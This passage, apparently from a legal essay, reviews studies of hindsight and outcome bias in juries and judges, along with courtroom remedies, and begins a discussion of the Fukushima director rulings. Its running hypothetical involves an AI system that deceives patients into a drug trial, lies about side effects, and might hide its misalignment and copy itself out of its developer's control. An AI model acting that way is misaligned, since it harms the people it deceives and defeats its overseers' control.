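Hastie and Viscusi also gave the railroad case to 95 state judges. The share who decided against the railroad rose from 15 percent to 25 percent in hindsight. The sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant, though the researchers expected that a larger one would have confirmed it. The judges' estimates of the probability of an accident rose much more, nearly doubling in hindsight as the jurors' did.

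The judges seem to have resisted hindsight mainly when they applied the law to their inflated estimates. In the hindsight group, no judge awarded punitive damages if their estimate put the expected harm at 3.6 times the cost of repairs or less, although under the Hand formula the railroad would be negligent at any ratio above 1.

Researchers found something similar when they gave 235 psychiatrists hypothetical cases of patients with suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Those who knew that a suicide or killing had followed gave higher estimates of the risk at the time of release, but were no more likely to judge the treating psychiatrist negligent. According to *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity*, the investigators found this "somewhat reassuring". It is reassuring about verdicts, but N is an estimate of risk, and knowing the outcome changed the risk estimates.

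Other experiments on judges have had mixed results. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described a lawsuit to 167 federal magistrate judges and told each judge that an appeals court had ruled in one of three ways. The judges tended to say that the ruling they had been told about had been the most likely. But *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), by the same researchers, found that knowing a search had turned up evidence made little difference to judges' rulings on whether the police had grounds for it. Judges decide that question under detailed case law, which may leave less room for a general impression of how likely something was, and no such case law exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

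Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) tested 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers, on a criminal negligence case. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes the results. Judges who knew the outcome found the specific harm that had occurred more foreseeable, and for that reason found negligence more often. Knowing the outcome made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether harm of some kind had been foreseeable. They suggest that this vaguer question may have meant different things to the two groups, because those who knew the outcome would have had it in mind when they answered.

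### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The evidence on whether people judge a decision more harshly when the outcome is more severe is inconsistent. In a study that Peters describes, anesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases of patients injured under anesthesia. Their ratings of whether the care had been appropriate fell by 31 percent when they believed an injury was permanent rather than temporary. But in the railroad case, jurors decided against the railroad 66 percent of the time when the accident had done $240,000 of damage and 68 percent of the time when it had done $24 million. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports that a meta-analysis by Robbennolt (2000) found average correlations of only 0.08 between the severity of an outcome and judgments of responsibility, and 0.17 between severity and blame.

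The amount of damage barely affected the railroad jurors' decisions, which should reassure defendants who fear that a severe accident will guarantee a harsh verdict. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants a jury to calculate N, which is supposed to rise in proportion to the harm. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million. If the worst likely loss was $24 million, the repair was worthwhile at any accident probability above 9.6 percent, but if it was $240,000, the repair would not have paid for itself even if an accident had been certain. Jurors could reasonably have thought that a $240,000 accident might easily have been worse, but a hundredfold difference in the harm still left their decisions almost unchanged.

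Vivid evidence probably strengthens the bias. Giroux and colleagues list visual and auditory evidence as possible sources of it. In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese and colleagues (2006) found more hindsight bias among people who watched computer animations of road accidents than among people who read descriptions with diagrams. Lawyers for the drug-trial patients could play a recording of the system lying to a frightened woman about the drug's side effects. The recording would be proper evidence of what the system did, but it could also make jurors feel that anyone would have foreseen it.

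Deliberation might help, because jurors have to explain their views to people who disagree. The few studies Peters found, of groups of three to five people, showed a slight reduction in hindsight bias. He hopes juries of twelve would do better, but acknowledges that groups usually end up where the majority began, and sometimes somewhere more extreme. If 57 percent of jurors start out against the defendant, discussion could easily turn that biased majority into a unanimous verdict.

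Peters also hopes that the richer evidence and higher stakes of a real court case will make jurors think harder. But Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning about causes, because people who want to explain an event concentrate on whatever led up to it and neglect whatever pointed the other way. On their view, the remedy is to think specifically about how things could have turned out differently. A court case could encourage either kind of thinking, but the patients' lawyers will spend days explaining how the system came to deceive people, and the company's lawyers may spend much less time on the ordinary trial that everyone expected in May.

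Outcome bias can further distort jurors' judgments even if they know the exact probability of a bad outcome. In an experiment by Baron and Hershey, participants learned that 8 percent of patients died from a certain heart operation. They still rated a surgeon's decision to operate more highly when the patient survived. Nobes and his co-authors found that when people judge accidents, a bad outcome increases blame mostly by making the person responsible seem more negligent. In one of their two experiments, though, the outcome had a strong direct effect on how much punishment people wanted, and they usually wanted severe punishment only if the person seemed negligent and the result was also bad.

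### The case that the danger is overstated

Peters thinks hindsight bias is real but doubts it makes the tort system unfair to defendants overall, because other features of the system work in their favor. Jurors are often suspicious of people who sue. In a study of Delaware jurors who had heard cases against businesses, four in five agreed that people are too quick to sue, and only about a third thought most plaintiffs have legitimate grievances.

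Real verdicts offer some support. In one study of malpractice cases, doctors won 58 percent of the trials that their own insurer's consultants had called indefensible. In another, anesthesiologists reviewed twelve scenarios based on jury trials and clearly disagreed with the verdict in five. In four of those five, the jury had cleared a doctor whom the reviewers thought careless. An older comparison of judges and juries found that judges disagreed with 10 of 54 verdicts for plaintiffs and 11 of 46 for defendants, which gives no sign that juries favor plaintiffs.

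Peters recognizes that such comparisons are limited because the cases that reach juries are not a random sample. Lawyers who expect hindsight to hurt their side may settle the cases where it would hurt most. The comparisons also cannot show what juries would have decided without knowing the outcome, so even a large bias might not appear in the totals.

His other argument is about injured patients who never sue. A New York study found only one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. If most careless doctors pay nothing, judging the few who are sued somewhat too harshly may bring overall deterrence closer to the right level. Lempert makes a similar point about punitive damages, though he calls it speculative and doubts that an excessive award in one case can make up for an inadequate award in another.

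This is a decent answer to a legislature that wants to protect defendants from hindsight and change nothing else. It doesn't help jurors decide what a particular company should have seen. It may also apply less well to AI developers than to doctors, because many jurors think of a doctor as someone who was trying to help and may not extend the same sympathy to a technology company. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), the legal scholar Valerie Hans found that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but are also more suspicious of injured people. The argument about people who never sue does apply to AI developers, since some patients might never find out that the drug-trial system had deceived them.

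### From a flood to a catastrophe

The experiments are a fairly good guide to one part of the drug-trial case, the jurors' decision about whether the company should have foreseen the patients' injuries. Those injuries happened, just as the flood did, so hindsight bias is very likely to affect the jurors' judgment.

N is further from anything in these studies. It concerns a catastrophe that did not happen, and the patients' expert put its probability at 0.2 percent, whereas people in the drawbridge experiment were mostly choosing between figures like 5 and 15 percent. To extend the results to 0.2 percent, we would have to know whether hindsight multiplies an estimate or adds percentage points to it. The difference is modest at 10 percent but very large at 0.2 percent. Peters reports that Rachlinski, reviewing the literature, put the increase at fifteen percent, which could mean either.

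The table applies several possibilities to the expert's estimate, with the catastrophe valued at $1 trillion as before.

| Effect of hindsight on the estimate | Risk | N |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | $2 billion |
| Multiplies it by 1.15 | 0.23% | $2.3 billion |
| Multiplies it by 1.4, like the drawbridge average | 0.28% | $2.8 billion |
| Doubles it, roughly as in the railroad case | 0.4% | $4 billion |
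| Adds 3.8 points, like the drawbridge average | 4% | $40 billion |
| Adds 15 points | 15.2% | $152 billion |

If hindsight multiplies the estimate, it matters much less than the choice of expert, since the three experts' values for N differed by a factor of 100. If it adds percentage points, it could outweigh everything the experts said. A juror who has just heard an expert say 0.2 percent is unlikely to answer 15 percent, but one who has heard no figure, perhaps because the judge excluded it, might. People also like round numbers, and a juror who thinks of 0.2 percent as "about 1 percent" raises N from $2 billion to $10 billion even if hindsight has no effect.

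The direction of the error is uncertain too. Jurors know that patients got hurt and that no catastrophe followed. Knowing about the deception could make them think that the system's misalignment was easy to foresee. If that led them to double the expert's 2 percent chance that the system would act if capable, N would double too. But the German judges rated only the harm that had occurred as more foreseeable, and an AI catastrophe is a different harm from a poisoned patient. Knowing that a catastrophe did not happen could even make it seem less likely than it looked in June. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that hindsight has a weaker effect for events that did not happen than for events that did, so this second effect may be the smaller of the two.

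Research on near misses suggests that knowing the outcome could still matter. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to evaluate a manager who had made questionable decisions on a space mission. When the mission escaped disaster only by luck, people rated the manager much as they did after a success, and far more favorably than after a failure. Jurors who thought this way about the drug-trial company would set N too low. They might also resist punishing the company for a catastrophe that never happened, since people's wish to punish depended so much on a bad result in the experiments by Nobes and colleagues.

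The drug-trial case combines a near miss with an actual injury. The patients' lawyers would present the injury as a glimpse of the catastrophe, while the company's lawyers would say the catastrophe didn't happen because it was never going to. The same jury could judge too harshly whether the company was careless about its patients and also underestimate the risk to everyone else.

Weil's argument relies on juries' mistakes averaging out, so a systematic error in either direction would be a problem for it. Kamin and Rachlinski observe that deterrence theory has always assumed random errors, and that systematic overestimates of risk would push companies to spend too much on precautions. Systematic underestimates would lead them to spend too little. Kneer and Skoczeń found in experiments that harmful outcomes distorted estimates of probability, which gives little reason to expect the errors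 to be random.

### Blaming the system itself

When the defendant's product is an AI system, jurors may also blame the system itself. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They could blame the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it, and the system. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69, or 36 percent, assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case.

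The law does not allow this, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay anyone. When the researchers explained that and asked participants to divide the fault again, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the deploying company in 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since removing one party and scaling up the rest increases each remaining party's share. After allowing for that effect, fault still moved toward the victim or the user in 27 percent of the judgments.

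A juror who thinks "the AI did it" might therefore go easier on the drug-trial company, which would offset some of the harshness that hindsight produces. We can't estimate the size of this offset from the experiment, because all the participants knew that harm had occurred and none judged the decision to deploy beforehand. They also divided fault without estimating probabilities. To measure hindsight bias about N, researchers would have to give some mock jurors only the company's file from before June 1, give others the same file and an account of what happened to the patients, and ask both groups how likely a catastrophe had looked on the day the company switched the system on.

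## Instructions, trial procedure and expert evidence against hindsight bias

A judge cannot make jurors forget that patients got hurt, but can warn them about hindsight, let the company's lawyers describe other ways the summer might have gone, admit an expert's estimate of the risk, or withhold the account of the incident until the jurors have estimated the risk themselves. Psychologists have tested versions of all four measures on mock jurors, and some worked much better than others.

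### Whether the outcome effect is a mistake

Kneer and Skoczeń ran the fullest set of tests, ten experiments with participants recruited online. In the first five, participants read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She took precautions against flooding in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, while in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. The other five experiments repeated the tests with a driver who speeds through an intersection on a usually deserted highway, with much the same results.

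People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely, with a Cohen's d of 0.66. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who read about the deaths gave a higher estimate than about 75% of those who read that nothing happened.

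The researchers then checked whether this is an error or whether people think that outcomes are relevant to probability. They showed 84 people both versions side by side, calling the second farmer Ms. Miller, and asked them to judge both women. Someone who believed that a flood proves it had been likely would still give the two farmers different probabilities. Only about one in five did. Answers within five points counted as the same because the on-screen slider was hard to set exactly. About four in five also rated the two women equally negligent. So most people seem to make a mistake by their own standards when they see only the farmer whose workers died.

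But only 49 percent of them thought the two farmers deserved the same punishment, and the outcome's effect on punishment was still 0.63. Many people apparently believe that results should count in deciding how severely to punish someone.

The side-by-side test is good evidence about how people understand probability, but it does not address Wittlin's point about hidden facts. Participants could see that the two farms differed only in the weather. Jurors never have that assurance about a real company, so they may still properly treat an accident as some evidence of a warning that nobody recorded.

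### Three remedies for the same flood

Kneer and Skoczeń tried three remedies on new groups of participants. In one experiment, participants estimated the chance of a flood before learning what happened and again afterward. In another, some participants read both possible endings before learning which had occurred. In the third, everyone read that the case had gone to court and that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5 percent.

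The table gives the size of the outcome's effect (d) on four judgments in the flood case.

| Remedy | Chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimating before learning the outcome | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Considering another ending | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Expert's figure of 5 percent | 0.10 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

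Estimating first did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on the estimated chance of harm, on negligence or on blame when the researchers pooled the flood and driving cases. Considering another ending helped more. It cut the outcome's effect on punishment by almost two thirds, from 1.22 in that experiment's comparison group.

The expert's figure reduced the outcome's effect on the estimate of risk more than the other remedies did. With a d of 0.10, the typical reader of the deadly version was at about the 54th percentile of the other group instead of the 75th. But d measures only the gap between the two groups, and over half of the participants still put the chance above the 5 percent they had just read. A remedy can therefore remove hindsight bias and still leave jurors with the wrong estimate. If everyone in both groups hears 5 percent and answers 10, the outcome has no effect,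 but N is twice as large as the expert's evidence supports.

The other difficulty is that jurors can use their estimate of N to increase the punishment. They are not supposed to consider how much punishment the company deserves when they estimate N. But if they may pick any value in a hundredfold range, a juror who is angry about what happened to the patients can pick the top of the range without disagreeing with anyone about the evidence.

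Estimating first could still help courts, despite its poor result. Participants made their first estimates before they knew the outcome, so hindsight could not bias those estimates, which did not differ significantly between the two groups. The bias appeared when the researchers asked again after revealing the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń think estimating first would be hard to use in court, but a judge who managed to get jurors' estimates before they learned what happened could rely on those and not ask again.

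### Warnings from the judge

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, because a judge only has to read it out. Kamin and Rachlinski found that a warning given after the evidence made almost no difference to verdicts about the drawbridge. In a patent experiment, mock jurors were told to avoid hindsight when deciding whether an invention had been obvious, but that instruction did not work either.

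In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) suggested that such warnings fail because they come after jurors have already fitted the facts to the outcome. He recruited 132 people online and gave each person one of two short cases. In one, a speaker urged a political rally to use "any means necessary", and people from the crowd killed two congressmen the next day. In the other, a student with a fake gun and a mask jumped out at his roommate for a video, and the roommate's grandfather had a heart attack. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know have happened. It asked them to view the facts "as someone who does not know the outcome".

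Participants' estimates of the likelihood of injury averaged 56.0 percent without the warning and 41.9 percent with it. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the warning had no effect. Taken separately, the result for the prank was significant at the usual 5 percent threshold (p = 0.018), but the result for the rally (p = 0.073) met only the looser 10 percent threshold that Conklin used.

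The study had no foresight group, so nobody knows what participants would have answered without knowing about the injuries. If they would have said 30 percent, the warning removed a little over half of the bias, but if they would have said 50 percent, it pushed them 8 points too low. Participants had read that estimates like theirs tend to be too high, so those who wanted to cooperate may have lowered their estimates even if they were not biased. Conklin also had no group that read the same warning after the facts, so his explanation about timing depends on comparing his results with those of other researchers, who used different cases and wording.

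Giving instructions early has some independent support. In *Juror Competence in Civil Trials* (ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, 1993), 48 people eligible for jury service listened to a tort trial with four plaintiffs whose claims differed in merit. Those who heard the legal instructions before the evidence distinguished clearly among the four plaintiffs. Early instructions can therefore help jurors sort evidence, though the instructions in this study did not concern hindsight.

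The content of a warning probably matters as well. Conklin quotes two instructions that Clarkson and colleagues (2002) gave to mock jurors judging an auditor. The first, which had no effect, defined hindsight bias and said that researchers had found it in jurors. The second, which worked, added that jurors know things the auditor could not have known, such as that a recession later deepened, and that using this knowledge against the auditor is inappropriate and unfair. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper similarly found that jurors in a price-fixing case were more likely to follow an instruction that came with an explanation than a bare command.

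Clarkson and colleagues also found practically no bias among mock jurors who learned that a negligent auditor could face severe fines or expulsion from the profession. A judge would hesitate to give real jurors this kind of information. In the drug-trial case, jurors told that a high N could cost the company billions of dollars might lower their estimate out of sympathy for its employees or raise it because they want the company to pay.

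For the drug-trial jury, the best-supported instruction would come before the evidence, explain why it is unfair to use later knowledge, and name specific things the company could not have known on June 1. But it could not name the deception without revealing the incident. A general warning would also have to avoid suggesting that the right estimate is low. "Do not let what you learned later raise or lower your estimate" would be fairer to the patients than Conklin's wording, though it might have less effect.

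### Describing how else things could have gone

Researchers have also tried getting people to think through a different outcome. Lowe and Reckers (1994) told mock jurors about an auditor who had considered a company stable six months before it failed. The jurors judged the auditor less harshly if they first rated the probability of other outcomes in which the company stayed solvent. When other researchers tried to get state judges to consider alternatives, it made no difference.

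Conklin dismisses such exercises for trials because a court is unlikely to let a lawyer set jurors a written task. That obstacle is smaller than he suggests if the judge sets the task, since Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already lets judges ask juries for written findings on particular facts. But the task should be short. In one experiment, people who had to think of many alternatives showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they found it hard and concluded that the alternatives were far-fetched.

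A defense lawyer can also reduce hindsight bias through the closing argument. In *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, Stallard and Worthington (1998) showed people videotaped closing arguments in a commercial case about a board's decision. Without a warning about hindsight, 57 percent found the decision negligent. This fell to 37 percent when the defense lawyer warned jurors that the plaintiff wanted to turn them into Monday-morning quarterbacks and asked them to focus on the time before the outcome. The warning removed about 70 percent of the gap between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine for trial consultants, reports that a successful argument included a plausible alternative outcome, information that nobody could have had until later, repeated appeals to think about the earlier period, and an explicit caution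 against hindsight.

The remedy that failed in Kamin and Rachlinski's study also included an appeal from the city's lawyer, so a caution alone may not be enough. Stallard and Worthington thought the lawyer in their study succeeded because he gave jurors another story. In the drug-trial case, the company's lawyer could describe a system that runs short of participants, reports the shortage to its supervisors and waits while they extend the deadline. This should help the jurors judge whether deception of patients was foreseeable.

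Imagining other outcomes could easily backfire when jurors turn to N. A catastrophe is also an alternative outcome, and people tend to find a scenario more likely once they can picture it. The patients' lawyer can use the same technique to describe the system hiding its misalignment for another year, copying itself out of the company's control and doing $1 trillion of damage. Jurors who had just practiced imagining other outcomes might find that story more convincing than its 0.2 percent probability warrants.

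### Splitting the trial

Bifurcation means splitting a trial so that the jury decides on the defendant's conduct before it hears about the harm. Rule 42(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order separate trials of separate issues to avoid prejudice, among other reasons. A federal appeals court said in *Hydrite Chemical v. Calumet Lubricants* (1995) that a judge may divide a case wherever this best reduces overlapping evidence or otherwise makes the trial cheaper or more accurate, so the split does not have to fall between liability and damages.

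Courts split trials because jurors use evidence for the wrong purpose. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered how badly the plaintiff was hurt when they decided whether the defendant was liable. Another found that they considered how badly the defendant had behaved when they set compensation.

Defendants do better in split trials. Horowitz and Bordens (1990) ran a simulated trial over a toxic substance. When juries heard all the issues together, 85.4 percent of their verdicts on general causation (whether the substance could cause such injuries at all) favored the plaintiffs, compared with 68.6 percent when they heard the issues separately. These verdicts concerned a scientific fact and did not require jurors to reconstruct an earlier point of view, so they are only indirect evidence about hindsight bias. In real cases in the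 Northern District of Illinois, defendants won about a third of ordinary trials and over half of split ones. But judges could choose which cases to split, and the plaintiffs' claims in those cases may have been weaker.

Testing whether splitting removes hindsight bias requires a comparison with people who don't know the outcome. Matt Groebe, a doctoral student in psychology, reported such a comparison in The Jury Expert. He gave students transcripts adapted from the drawbridge case. Some decided whether the town should hire an operator, without knowing whether a flood would happen. Others judged the town after a flood, either with or without evidence of how bad the damage was. His results appear below with those for two remedies described above.

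| Remedy | Against the defendant in foresight | In hindsight, without the remedy | In hindsight, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about hindsight (drawbridge) | 24% | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| Defense closing argument (board's decision) | 29% | 57% | 37% |
| Split trial (drawbridge, adapted) | 41% | 95% | 54% |

Splitting the trial removed about three quarters of the gap. Groebe concludes that it essentially eliminated hindsight bias because the remaining difference, between 41 and 54 percent, was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since a real difference of 13 points could easily fail to reach significance in a small experiment. He also found that the groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of how likely a flood had been. The evidence of damage changed people's opinion of the town more than their estimate of the risk, which looks more like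 outcome bias than hindsight bias.

His second experiment suggests that asking jurors to think about catastrophe can make them more likely to find against the defendant. All participants read the split-trial transcript, which left out the evidence of damage. Before deciding, half of them wrote about the most likely result of the flood. The other half read about the recent floods in Nashville and then wrote about the most severe result. The town lost 52 percent of the verdicts in the first group and 76 percent in the second. Jurors who don't know what happened will still imagine an outcome, and estimating N requires them to imagine the worst one.

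Conklin raises several practical objections to splitting a trial. Jurors will guess that someone was hurt, because otherwise there would be no trial. An injured plaintiff may have to testify in the first phase, perhaps in a wheelchair. Some witnesses have to testify twice, and the extra time costs everyone money. A reader of Groebe's article objected that splitting is unfair to plaintiffs, because more of them lose before the jury hears what they suffered. Groebe replied that negligence depends on conduct, not on the size of the injury. He also noted that juries award more when a split trial does reach damages, as Horowitz and Bordens found.

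The jurors' guess does less damage when the disaster at issue never happened. In the drawbridge case, anyone who guessed that there had been a flood had guessed the event whose probability they had to estimate. A juror in the drug-trial case might guess that a patient fell ill, but new drugs sometimes make people ill even when everyone behaves well. The juror could infer little from that guess about whether the AI system lied, and nothing about whether it might have caused a $1 trillion catastrophe. The jurors could estimate N from the company's file as of June 1 before they heard how the system failed.

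Splitting the trial would also limit how much the jurors' wish to punish affects N, because they would choose a figure before they met the patients. But *The Impact of Jury Instructions*, which tested ways to stop a defendant's carelessness from affecting compensation, found that specific instructions helped and splitting the trial did not. *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, an experiment with 59 deliberating groups of five to seven people, did find that splitting made compensation vary less between groups and made extremely high awards less common.

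### Experts who do not know what happened

Expert witnesses usually read the file after the incident, so hindsight can affect their figures before the jury hears them. *Hindsight Bias* lists several medical studies of this problem. In one, Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) concluded that hindsight critically affects how clinicians rate care when they review old case notes.

Experience may offer some protection against hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of committing another crime. The novices showed significant hindsight bias, which a simple warning reduced, while the professionals showed none. But each of the three conditions included only about 16 professionals, so the researchers could have missed a moderate bias. In the larger study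 described earlier, psychiatrists did give higher risk estimates when they knew that a patient had died or killed someone.

A court could avoid the question by using an expert who has not heard of the incident. A neutral go-between would send her the company's file up to June 1 and ask her to estimate the system's capability, its propensity to act and the size of the harm. She would explain her estimates to the jury in the first phase, and a different expert would testify later about how the incident happened. Sending her five files from similar deployments, without telling her which one led to a lawsuit, would be even better. If she gave all five a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the jury should know that.

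This would be hard to arrange. Other companies have little reason to hand over their files. The people best qualified to judge an AI system follow the news about AI, and they would hear within a day about a system that tricked patients into a dangerous drug trial. The go-between could look for an expert who wrote an assessment before the incident, but there may not be one. Even an expert who hadn't heard about the incident could guess what had happened if lawyers who knew the outcome chose the documents and gave her a file full of memos about deceived patients. The judge would have to make sure that the file also included the other concerns the staff raised that spring.

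### Language models with earlier training data

A language model cannot have learned about an event from training data that end before it. IPWatchdog's *Hindsight Bias in Patent Examination* (2023) made an early proposal to use this against hindsight in patent law, with a model that would represent a skilled person limited to what existed before the invention. For N, a court could give such a model the June 1 file and ask for the probability of each pathway.

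Telling a current model to ignore later events does not fully work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap between the models' performance on events that their training data covered and on events that came later. It worked worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33 percent, perhaps because the models had seen so much coverage of those events. Knowledge of a notorious AI incident could be just as hard to suppress.

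The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204, though the two did about equally well on events that neither had seen. Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned anything after the cutoff, yet they had the larger gap. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also found that such instructions have limits, though they show some potential.

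Some researchers have instead trained models only on old text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models this way and describe their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what can be predicted without leaked knowledge. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, but at 1.3 billion parameters these models are tiny by current standards and would interpret a safety file poorly. Old text can also contain later additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that its models' knowledge generally stopped at their cutoff dates but could not rule out leaks.

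For a decision made in June 2026, the practical choice is an ordinary model released before June 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the training cutoff dates developers state are unreliable and treats the release date as the safe limit, unless someone has since updated the standing instructions that accompany each question. A court could use a capable model whose weights were public by May, disconnect it from the internet and let both sides run the same questions.

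That would deal with hindsight in the model, but lawyers would still choose the documents and word the questions. Good scores on tournament questions are also weak evidence that a model can distinguish a 0.02 percent risk of catastrophe from a 2 percent one, so a judge applying Rule 702 would probably keep its figure from the jury. For now, the model is best used as a check on the human experts. If an expert found a warning in the file obvious, but a model from May did not mention it in a hundred attempts, the other side's lawyer could ask whether hindsight had influenced the expert.

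### An order of trial for the drug case

The remedies work best together because each deals with a different part of the problem. A judge in the drug-trial case could have the jurors consider the company's decisions in the order it made them, and learn at each stage only what the company knew or should have known by then.

1. Before trial, the judge settles which documents and test results belong in the file for June 1. The judge also excludes potential jurors who have read about the incident.
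2. The jurors hear a warning before any evidence. It explains why later knowledge is unfair to use and does not suggest that estimates should be low.
3. The jurors hear the June 1 file and decide in writing whether deploying the system was careless toward the people in the trial. They do this before anyone mentions catastrophe, since imagining the worst makes people harsher.
4. If they find carelessness, the experts testify about catastrophe, preferably including one who does not know about the incident. The jurors write down their estimate of N, and the judge does not ask for it again.
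5. The jurors learn about the nurse's warning of September 10. They decide whether leaving the system on for forty more days was careless and, if so, estimate N for that decision.
6. Only then do they hear from the patients and decide what caused their injuries and how much compensation they should get.

The patients' lawyers would oppose this plan, with some justification. They would have to argue the main issue without their clients, and could lose on the June deployment before anyone described an injury. They would also lose the chance to use the incident fairly to challenge a witness. If an engineer testifies at the third stage that the system never deceived anyone in testing, they cannot confront him with what it did in July until the jurors have fixed N. The judge could reduce this problem by questioning such witnesses before trial, without the jury, and admitting the incident early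 if one of them seems to be lying.

The plan is weakest at the fourth stage. The best-tested way to protect an estimate from hindsight is to provide an expert's figure, but Kneer and Skoczeń tested this with only one expert, whom nobody contradicted. The drug-trial jurors would hear three rival figures. Withholding the incident keeps it from influencing which expert they believe, but doesn't give them a reason to believe one over another.

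Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge could appoint a neutral expert, as judges in much of continental Europe do. That would come closer to the conditions of the experiment, though the parties could still call their own experts. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose experts carefully because a single figure has so much influence, and they suggest that such evidence should follow the scientific consensus. There is no such consensus on AI catastrophe, so if the jurors accepted the appointed expert's figure, the judge would in effect decide N by choosing the expert.

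## How courts have treated written estimates of disaster

The drug-trial experts had to reconstruct a risk that nobody at the company had put into figures. In two real disputes, the people responsible for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and for the safety of the Boeing 737 MAX had dated estimates of disaster in their files beforehand. Such estimates should make hindsight less of a problem, because they show the court what someone thought at the time. But the Fukushima judges had the estimates and still disagreed about what the plant's directors should have done.

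### The forecast and the calculation

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors. Three of them melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), already had two relevant estimates.

The Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published the first in July 2002. Its experts counted three large tsunami-causing earthquakes in about 400 years along the Japan Trench, off the northeast coast. They assumed that the next could happen anywhere along the trench and was equally likely in any year. At that rate one would expect 0.225 such earthquakes in 30 years, so the chance of at least one is

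1 − e^(−0.225) ≈ 0.20, or 20 percent

For any particular stretch of about 200 kilometers, such as the one off Fukushima, they put the chance at about 6 percent.

TEPCO produced the second estimate itself. In early 2008 its engineers had a subsidiary calculate what would happen if an earthquake like the one of 1896 struck off Fukushima in the worst possible place. The calculated tsunami reached 15.7 meters above the local reference level at the plant, where the first four reactor buildings stood on ground at 10 meters. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes this height to the 2002 assessment, but that document gave no height for the plant.

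On June 10, 2008, the engineers showed the figure to the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. He asked for more information, and that summer he decided to have a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the forecast before TEPCO committed to any construction. When the tsunami came, the plant had no protection against water above 10 meters.

### Two Tokyo courts

TEPCO shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion according to Fortune (2022). The sum covered decommissioning, decontamination and compensation to victims. The court said a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). It held that the directors should have promptly ordered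 protection against a tsunami.

The Tokyo High Court reversed this on June 6, 2025, and the directors now owe nothing. The judges in both courts knew the disaster had happened, so hindsight alone cannot explain why they disagreed.

News reports generally said the High Court found such a massive tsunami unforeseeable. The full judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, is more specific. The shareholders did not have to show that the directors could have foreseen a tsunami as large as the real one. Any tsunami even slightly above 10 meters would have been enough, because it could have cut the power. The dispute was over how strong the evidence for such a tsunami had to be, and the court reasoned as follows:

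1. A meltdown is so terrible that nobody may keep running a plant that a tsunami could flood at any time.
2. Seawalls take years to build, so directors who foresaw such a tsunami would have had to shut the plant down in the meantime.
3. They would also have had to shut down a second plant nearby. The two supplied about 23 percent of the electricity in TEPCO's area, so the shutdown would have raised prices and disrupted people's lives.
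4. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the electricity supply.

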